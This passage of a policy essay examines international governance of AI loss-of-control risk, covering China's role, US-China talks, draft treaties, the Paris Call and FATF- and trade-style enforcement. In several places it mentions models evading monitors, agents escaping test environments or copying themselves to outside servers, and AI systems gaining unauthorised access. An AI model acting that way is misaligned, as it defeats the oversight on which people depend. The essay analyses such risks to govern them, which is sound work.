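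There is better evidence that the organisers kept China out. According to Elmgren and Guest, the organisers did not invite China to San Francisco, and some American officials had reportedly opposed China's attendance at Bletchley a year earlier. In September 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said officials were still working out which scientists might come. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the San Francisco meeting as individuals. The organisers apparently wanted to hear from Chinese scientists without admitting the Chinese state, although they might have decided differently if China had had an institute by then.

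Fear of a public refusal is the hardest explanation to check because it concerns what officials privately expected. Elmgren and Guest argue that China would have been humiliated if it had copied a Western model to join a Western-led club and the club had then passed it over. This explanation is plausible and fits well with the others. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to block them, they had less reason to settle the quarrel between Beijing and Shanghai and create an institute.

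China's lack of a safety institute is now a less convincing explanation for its absence from the Network, because China launched a counterpart in February 2025 and was still not a member seventeen months later. Either some existing members do not want China in the Network, or China does not want to join, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which.

### China's counterpart

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing one institution over the others.

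DigiChina listed eight members of CnAISDA at its launch. They include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry. The Beijing institute that had bid for the national role was not listed, but its leader, the scientist Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's experts.

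Several of the people involved have warned for years about losing control of AI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises China's State Council, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. The association's most prominent public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

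CnAISDA's formal authority is much less impressive. Fu said that it had government support, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning agency, confirmed this. But in mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did.

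A document presented at its launch urges scientists and governments to agree on warning thresholds, so that they could act before an AI system caused a "catastrophic or existential" disaster. It also proposes that the UN be the central forum and that the world's safety institutes exchange good practice. An owner of loss-of-control risk would need such thresholds, so other governments have something specific to discuss with China.

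In July 2025 CnAISDA held panels with foreign experts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on subjects such as technical verification and the risks from AI agents. It also reissued voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, signed the original commitments but not the reissued ones, according to AI Frontiers. A year later the association organised a closed-door discussion on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

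Its member institutions have done more of the technical work. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. They ran the tests partly with software from the British institute. CAICT has since invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

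AI Frontiers concluded in October 2025 that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against risks of global scale. CnAISDA would now be an adequate partner for discussing test methods, but it would be a poor representative in an international risk owner that inspects laboratories, because it has no evident power to make a Chinese company admit inspectors. The Chinese government itself would have to join such a body.

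### Should the Network admit China?

The first argument for admitting China is that some of the risk arises there. Adan and colleagues describe China as the most notable country near the frontier that does not belong to the Network, and point out that no country is immune to unsafe AI systems. Common testing standards would also be less useful if they did not apply in the second-largest developer state. Finally, a permanent contact would help in an emergency, because foreign officials would know whom to call and would already have agreed with that person on what counts as an incident.

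The most practical objection to admitting China is that evaluation results could leak. An evaluation may reveal how well a model assists with cyberattacks, or which techniques bring out its full abilities, and a rival could use this to build more powerful systems. Companies might stop voluntarily giving institutes access to unreleased models if they thought the results would reach Beijing.

Supporters can reply that the Network does not need to pool this material. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing access to unreleased models even among the Network's existing members, some of which have weaker cybersecurity than the American and British institutes. Sharing definitions of incidents, testing standards and evaluation software carries far less risk. This is a good answer for most of the Network's present work, but it is weaker for loss of control. There, the most useful evidence may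 be how a model evaded its monitors, and publishing the method could help others build a model that does the same.

Another objection is that membership would legitimise a rival. American officials have accused China of misusing AI, and giving it a seat beside democratic governments could suggest that those officials had dropped the complaint. But China already has seats in the UN's AI bodies and has founded an organisation of its own, so excluding it from a technical network does little to reduce its standing. A stronger objection is that existing members would be giving China something it may want without getting a commitment in return. They could address this by making admission conditional on useful commitments, such as a named emergency contact and regular reports on dangerous test results.

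Opponents also doubt that Chinese institutions would be independent. DigiChina notes that all of CnAISDA's participants are subject to state supervision. One of them, the China Center for Information Industry Development, provides testing services to the military industry, according to Singer and colleagues. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign organisations. The listing does not forbid scientific discussion, but according to AI Frontiers it will probably discourage contact.

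Independence from government is an odd test for this group, since every member is a government body and the American institute openly promotes national interests. A better test is whether an institute would report a dangerous result about one of its own country's leading companies. Nobody outside China can be confident that CnAISDA would do this. Other members should have to pass the same test.

Adan and colleagues propose three tiers of membership. Core members would vote and have access to all shared resources, associates would join working groups without voting, and observers would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers. The Bletchley summit set a precedent by inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Temporary project groups would be the safest start because a failed collaboration would end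 with the project.

Second-class membership might offend a government that was already worried about embarrassment. Joint work on selected topics avoids this problem because it requires no formal status. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical means of verification. It also wants the United States to use its bilateral dialogue with China to work on joint guidelines.

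Another advantage of joint work is that participants can stop short of anything sensitive. For the Network as it now operates, associate status or a few joint projects would bring, at modest risk, most of the benefit of admitting China. An owner with powers of inspection would need much more from China.

### A coalition of democracies

Some advocates of a club would keep shared values as a condition of admission and make membership far more consequential. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls on democracies to form a global coalition to build AI according to their common values. Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety policies, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and reject the use of AI for repression.

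The safety policies would build on Amodei's proposals for the United States. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Other countries would adopt compatible standards.

Amodei's coalition would start with democracies that already agree and admit other countries once they were prepared to meet its standards. It would make membership steadily more attractive and exclusion more damaging, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". Amodei argues that if that proved impossible, democracies would still be in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

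Amodei's proposal resembles the advice of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom to begin with the most committed states. It also addresses the free-rider problem, because chips are a benefit that a club can withhold from outsiders. But Downs and his co-authors would choose founders for their willingness to accept strict rules, whereas Amodei would choose them for their political systems. These criteria can favor quite different states. The United States would be essential to a coalition of democracies, yet its executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

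The proposal would also leave each member with full authority over its own affairs. That makes joining easier, but the coalition could not inspect a laboratory whose government objects. Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not evidence that it is wrong.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, objects that a catastrophic failure of control would harm the coalition's members and non-members alike. Ryan argues that verification requires access to the places where the risks are, including countries the members do not trust, and that states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan also notes that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were designed for rivals as well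 as friends. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as Cold War logic, with democracies using supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies.

Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly begin talks on verifying frontier AI. Eventually, a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Ryan concedes that verification is hard, noting that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. Ryan concludes from this that governments should start early.

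The objection about borders is correct but limited, because safety rules inside the coalition would protect outsiders too. It is strongest when the dangerous model comes from a laboratory outside the coalition, or when an escaped agent is running on servers there. The members' own testing rules would do nothing in those cases, and members would need help from governments they had spent years trying to exclude.

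Amodei's best reply is that the coalition would slow laboratories outside it by denying them chips, and would give their governments a strong reason to join. Ryan does not explain why the United States or China would let a UN body restrict their most valuable systems. Still, a universal body could agree on emergency contacts or the shutdown of rented servers before solving that problem.

The main obstacle for China may be the range of subjects the coalition covers. A Chinese government might accept tests for loss of control, since Chinese safety experts already call for warning thresholds. It is much less likely to accept a rule against AI-powered repression that Amodei wrote with governments like it in mind. Amodei has a serious reason to combine the two, because his essay treats permanent, AI-enabled tyranny as a danger in its own right. But an owner responsible only for loss of control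 could leave repression to other institutions, and would then have one less reason to exclude a state whose laboratories it needs to see.

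## Which states an owner cannot do without

An international body can start work before every important state has joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and China did not join until 1984. But an owner of AI risk would achieve little without a critical mass, meaning the smallest group of states that could reduce the danger. The obvious candidates are states that can order a frontier developer to stop, control key inputs such as advanced chips, or could soon build frontier models themselves.

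### Who could stop, supply or join the frontier developers

A government can order a developer to stop if it has legal authority over the company and the computers it uses. The United States has this authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China has it over DeepSeek and Alibaba. Using it quickly may be harder. Without mandatory licensing, the US government might have to rely on emergency powers or pass a new law. China makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but a model could escape before then, during training or internal testing.

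Britain comes closest to having similar authority, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. California cannot sign a treaty, but it has some authority over the several leading laboratories based there. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reports that California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested that cooperation with China might move slowly in Washington and that California could try it first.

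Control over chips is more widely spread. Nvidia and other American companies design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. An owner that wanted to track the world's AI chips would need help from most of these places.

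Taiwan is an awkward case for a universal forum. China claims the island and the UN does not admit it, so a body open only to UN members would lack one of the most important chip suppliers. Some international bodies include both China and Taiwan. The WTO admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a separate customs territory, and both are also members of APEC, a group of Pacific economies.

Foreign suppliers have less influence over China than they once did. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, though Bessent thought they were probably many years behind. He has an interest in presenting American controls as effective, but the small number of orders suggests that China is willing to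 accept worse chips to become less dependent. China also controls rare earths, and its restrictions on exporting them in 2025, a response to American tariffs, cut supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The hardest states to identify are those that could soon build frontier models. France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all have companies or institutes that train large models, but few of the notable models in the UN panel's count for 2025 came from outside the United States and China. These states need not be founders if the owner watches their progress and admits them before they reach the frontier. If the owner waits too long, it will have to negotiate with a government that already has a valuable laboratory to protect.

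| Test | States that meet it now | States that partly meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Can order a frontier developer to stop | United States, China | United Kingdom |
| Controls a key input | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | China |
| Builds frontier models or could soon | United States, China | France, United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |

To prevent an accident at a frontier laboratory, an owner needs the United States and China above all. If it relies on tracking or withholding chips, the states that supply them are also essential.

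Founders can write a treaty so that it takes effect only once a critical mass of states has joined. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States withdrew in 2001, the remaining countries could still meet both thresholds, and the protocol took effect in 2005. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and it has never taken effect.

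A percentage rule is safer because it does not give every important state a veto, but it would help less with AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the UN panel's figures, so any threshold above 25% would require American membership, and any threshold above 85% would also require China's.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry called the 2026 meeting the first AI dialogue within those talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A few days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and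 endorsed a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the American and Chinese governments side by side. Both governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese statement uses AI, even though the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American statement and "in" November in the Chinese one.

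These differences matter less than what both governments left out. Stan points out that the White House did not define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an agent briefly escaped its test environment, an American official might consider it a routine bug, while a Chinese official might expect a call about it within the hour.

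The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue would be enough for global AI governance, said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Supporting the UN has required little of China so far, since no UN body can inspect a Chinese AI laboratory. Kratsios's objection is a more immediate obstacle. A smaller membership would not remove it, because he was rejecting outside control over American AI in general.

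Both sides had fairly specific plans for the November talks. Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 that they had been short of time in September and would turn to details at the next round. According to the article, the two governments were expected to discuss which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control and which incidents they must report. They would also have to settle how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't comply. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said the talks would cover methods for testing models before release. But according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

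Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

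The main AI result that Bessent announced was an agreement on military decisions. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement could prevent a dangerous military use of AI, but it would do nothing about a commercial agent that escapes from a company.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting. They may have held one privately, or they may count the summit as the promised round, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. The summit does not seem to have produced an agreed definition of an incident. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

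So far, the two states that matter most have agreed to warn each other and to talk. Both are useful parts of an owner's work, but the states have no common standards and no means of verification. Either side may refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An unrelated dispute could also halt the AI dialogue. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because the speaker of the House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. The present dialogue began inside trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

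### A draft treaty with a core of two

A much more ambitious proposal also starts with the United States and China, which would form its first Executive Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, far fewer than leading models already used when the draft appeared in November 2025. They would also move AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

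The case for starting with the United States and China is that nobody else could quickly take over the frontier if both stopped, whereas if only one stopped, the other would gain a large advantage. Since neither would trust the other's word, the draft relies heavily on verification. Chips are practical to check because they are physical objects made in only a few factories.

Other states would join later, and members would restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. This gives latecomers a strong reason to sign, but they may not have much say once they do. A government that joined to keep its chip supply would care whether it got a vote on the Council or only took on the treaty's obligations.

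The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The American position in November 2026 supports that assessment, since a government that resists even modest guardrails is unlikely to accept a ban on training larger models. A core of two states might still work for less demanding rules, such as common tests for whether a model can copy itself to outside machines.

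One objection to a Council of two rivals is that it can deadlock. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test, and China wants the Council to halt the company's training runs until investigators know why. The United States replies that the company has already fixed the problem. If each country has one vote, the Council does nothing and the company keeps training. A third member could break the tie, but neither government would readily let an outsider decide whether its best laboratory must close.

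The two powers might also collude. They could set a safety threshold just above what their own companies had built and forbid everyone else to reach it, or hide embarrassing incidents from other states. Collusion is less of a worry under the MIRI draft, because its training ban would hit American and Chinese companies hardest. It becomes more plausible if the core merely regulates frontier AI, since strict entry requirements would then protect the companies already at the frontier.

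The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for both sides of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of it together in the 1960s, which shows that bitter rivals can agree when both fear the same outcome. But the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory and has never joined. France and China, two of the five, joined only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. An AI treaty that expanded this slowly would leave countries outside it plenty of time to build frontier models.

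A core of two states therefore suits urgent tasks that need both governments, such as sending alerts or agreeing on a mutual pause. But other states would have good reason to deny it the final say over incidents that affect them.

### Coalitions without either power

While the United States and China were talking, a group of mostly middle powers (states with considerable wealth or influence that are not superpowers) asked for something closer to a full owner. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, says that AI systems have recently evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and for governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious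 incidents.

In its last request, the Call asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Together with the incident reports, these functions cover four of an owner's five tasks, all but coordinating a response. However, the signatories ask states to explore such an institution and do not promise to create one. The text also leaves open how states would vote, who would pay, and whether inspectors could enter a laboratory without the host government's consent.

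Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed the original Call, along with the president of the European Commission.

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia, the Middle East and Oceania:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa and North America:** Canada, Kenya and South Africa

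This group is broader than a coalition of democracies would be, but neither the United States nor China signed, and nor did Britain, France, Japan or India. Only half of the Network's ten members signed, counting the European Commission for the EU. The Netherlands was the only main chip supplier to sign. The Call remained open to other leaders, so some of the missing states could still join.

### The Paris Call

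Several of the missing governments supported a different text seven weeks later. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of leaders, companies and researchers on 9 November, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had also signed the Call for Control.

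Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

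The signatories made three main commitments: to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and to set up a public repository, which could include testing tools and results. The framework will cover misuse as well as "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", where misalignment means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The text gives the Network a role in making evaluations comparable and accessible to more countries.

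In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, disclose known risks, and support independent evaluation where this is "appropriate and proportionate". They also promise to have mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters for loss of control because a model can cause trouble before it is released. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. It would not help with an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere, or with a model whose weights anyone can download, and several signatories publish weights.

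Third, the signatories will share information about serious incidents, including "AI control incidents", and work towards rapid alerts. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. For a permanent arrangement, the text proposes only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. The Paris Call is therefore more specific than the Call for Control about what companies should do, but much less ambitious about institutions.

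CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc's article notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The text supports this criticism. It names no test result that would require a developer to pause, sets no deadline for the common framework, and includes no penalty for a company that ignores its promises. A government could reply that companies would have refused to sign anything stricter. If so, that is a reason not to treat their signatures as evidence of strict safety practices.

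### How far such a coalition could get

A coalition without the United States or China can still set norms. Canada and Norway, which signed both AI texts, also led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined, but it largely stopped using such mines after 1991. The norm weakened when governments felt less secure. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland, later left the treaty. A norm against releasing untested models would face similar pressure whenever a government feared losing the AI race.

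The Paris Call also shows that a coalition can get promises from American companies without their government. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the most important names on either list, since their models are at the frontier. Black Forest Labs, known for image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars, are much less likely to produce a runaway agent. Members could make the promises more binding by writing them into their own laws or purchasing contracts. A company could still withdraw, and would have a strong reason to if Google and Meta gained customers by moving faster.

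Evaluation may be the most practical service a coalition could offer. Britain's AI Security Institute has a large technical staff, and other members, especially those that cannot test models themselves, could use its methods and the shared repository. Companies might also prefer one respected evaluation to a different test in every country. However, evaluators would depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

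Members could also bargain for seats in whatever the United States and China create later. The Netherlands has ASML, Japan has important chip suppliers, and Britain has experienced evaluators. They would have more influence together than separately, especially if South Korea and Taiwan joined them. But this influence is limited, because ASML's machines contain American components, and Washington has used this to press the Netherlands to restrict sales. A better offer might be practical help that both powers need, such as a trusted place to check each other's test results.

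A coalition without the United States and China could not order Google or DeepSeek to stop a training run, or make either country admit inspectors or report an accident. If computing power is a fair measure of risk, all other states account for only about 10% of the total, so rules that cut their share by 90% would reduce total risk by only about 9%. The companies' promises might raise this figure, but only for as long as the companies kept them.

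The nuclear test ban treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect, but its preparatory commission already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. This is a good reason for a coalition to start work before the United States and China agree to join. But stations in other countries can pick up seismic waves from an underground explosion, and a dangerous result inside an AI laboratory produces no such signal. The coalition would usually learn of it only if the company, its government or a whistleblower chose to disclose it.

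## How a club can act on risks outside its members

A club has no authority over a laboratory in a non-member state, but that laboratory may need the members' banks, customers, chips or technical help. Members can offer access to these on condition that the laboratory's government adopts safety rules. Whether this works depends mostly on how badly the outsider needs them and whether it can get them elsewhere.

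### Public listing and financial pressure

The most developed example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 and which writes the international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has 40 members, two of which are regional organisations, according to PayAtlas, a guide to the payments industry. FATF's own list includes China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, so membership has long extended beyond the rich democracies that started it. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies. These bodies evaluate their own members, and the whole network includes over 200 jurisdictions, according to CFATF's *Global Network*, a page from the Caribbean body.

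An evaluation rates a country's laws against FATF's 40 recommendations and its results against 11 desired outcomes. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives an older version of the criteria, under which a country came under review if it did poorly on 20 or more recommendations or had low effectiveness on at least six outcomes. The government then had a year to improve. If it does not do enough, it agrees an action plan with FATF and goes on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. To get off the list, it must complete the plan and satisfy visiting experts that its reforms work. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains that FATF's members make every decision to list or delist a country by consensus at their plenary meeting.

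The list changes often. In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. FATF also told Vietnam that it would consider further steps unless the country made tangible improvements by the next meeting.

When FATF grey-lists a country, the pressure comes from banks and investors who treat the listing as a warning. FATF cannot fine the country. It does not require banks to apply stricter checks there, and it advises them against cutting off whole classes of customers. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The true effect may be smaller, because countries with weak financial supervision often have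 other problems that deter investors, and the model may not account for all of them. But even half of that loss would give local banks and companies a strong reason to press their government for reforms.

Listing works much less well on governments that are already isolated. FATF has a separate "black list" of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and it asks members to end banking relationships with North Korea. Yet according to FIN-FSA's summary, North Korea has become more connected to the international financial system, and Iran has failed to carry out most of its 2016 action plan. Powerful states can avoid being listed at all. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has never put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Listing Russia by consensus would need the agreement of members that still trade heavily with it.

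Critics also object that FATF imposes rules on states that have no seat. Members are not exempt, since South Africa, a member, was on the grey list until October 2025 (FATF 2025). But the June 2026 list included no country with its own seat (FATF 2026). Under its 2024 criteria, FATF gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion, and it generally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk (FATF 2024). It has also invited Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica to its meetings as guests. These changes make the process fairer, but most of the countries that must follow the standards still do not belong to the body that writes them.

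An international owner of AI risk could copy much of this procedure. Its evaluators would check whether a government can make developers test their models, can order a data centre to shut down, and can report an incident quickly. The owner would then publish a list of governments that fall short. But banks already have a legal duty to investigate their foreign customers, and few companies in AI have a similar duty. Members would probably have to create one, for example by making cloud companies apply extra checks to customers in listed countries.

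FATF's timetable would also be far too slow, because AI agents could become several times more capable during its one-year observation period. An AI owner would need to evaluate countries before they had a frontier developer and give them weeks to correct a serious fault.

### Market access and trade

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Its parties agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-parties, and later to stop selling CFCs to them. They also limited imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. A country outside the treaty therefore lost suppliers and customers, and its losses grew as more countries joined.

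The protocol exempted a non-party that could show it was following the same rules. This is a useful precedent for AI because a state might adopt a club's safety rules without wanting, or being able, to join. Taiwan, for example, could qualify for an exemption even if China's objections kept it out of the club.

Every UN member state eventually ratified the protocol, but the trade measures were only part of the reason. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and received money from a special fund. Chemical companies also developed substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable cost, whereas AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. Since almost every country joined, governments rarely had to use the trade bans, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of them contributed.

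The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested this in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if membership leaves it better off. Without a tariff, no region joins, because each prefers to benefit from the others' emissions cuts without making its own. At a carbon price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few per cent brings in most regions, but at $100 many stay out even with a 10% tariff.

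The tariff has to hurt a state more than complying would. For AI, a small trade penalty might persuade a state to name an emergency contact and pass a law on shutting down servers, because both are easy to do. But it would not persuade a state to stop its best laboratory from training larger models if the government expected those models to bring enormous wealth or military power.

The threat of a small tariff is also credible, because the club's members have some reason to carry it out. A tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so large importers can gain from one. Retaliation could easily wipe out this gain, as China's restrictions on rare earths might have done in 2025.

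*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest proposal of this kind for AI. It would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation authorities judge whether another country supervises its airlines properly. A certified government would license any developer that uses more than about 10^24 operations to train a model, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies and the international body would check the regulators' work, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn a laboratory's secrets.

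Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export chips and models to it. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and that trade would then draw in others.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a weak and a strong version of this penalty. Under the weak version, each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade. Under the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually find it difficult to agree on punishing a violator, but the strong version would make punishment the default, so they would have to agree in order to prevent it. Trager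 and colleagues acknowledge that the strong version could collapse if a very large market left, because other members might follow to protect their trade with it.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can recognise a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but a car looks the same whether or not its engineers used an uncertified model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs, and decided that restricting such products was impractical. According to Johnson (2025), in *Upgraded requirements*, most customs agencies already cannot examine the components and suppliers in complex supply chains. International Trade Insights (2026) describes exporters sending goods through third countries, where new labels or documents can make the goods appear to come from elsewhere.

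Software may not pass through customs. The law firm Finnegan notes that Section 337, a US import law, focuses on goods, and that software raises unusual questions of jurisdiction. Trager and colleagues also expect that governments would have to adapt their trade controls for software. It would be easier to restrict the companies that deliver the service, for example by forbidding payment firms and cloud providers to deal with an uncertified developer. Nordhaus's uniform tariff also avoids the problem, because officials need to know only which country the goods came from.

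Even a perfect import ban would only restrict sales, but loss of control can begin during training or internal testing. A company that hopes to sell its model abroad might accept early tests to protect its future income, but a military laboratory or a company with a huge home market has much less reason to. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal.

### Chips on condition of safety rules

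A club can act earlier by denying a developer the chips it would need to train a dangerous model. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply chain this way. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The club's members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would also stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, mainly by withholding chips.

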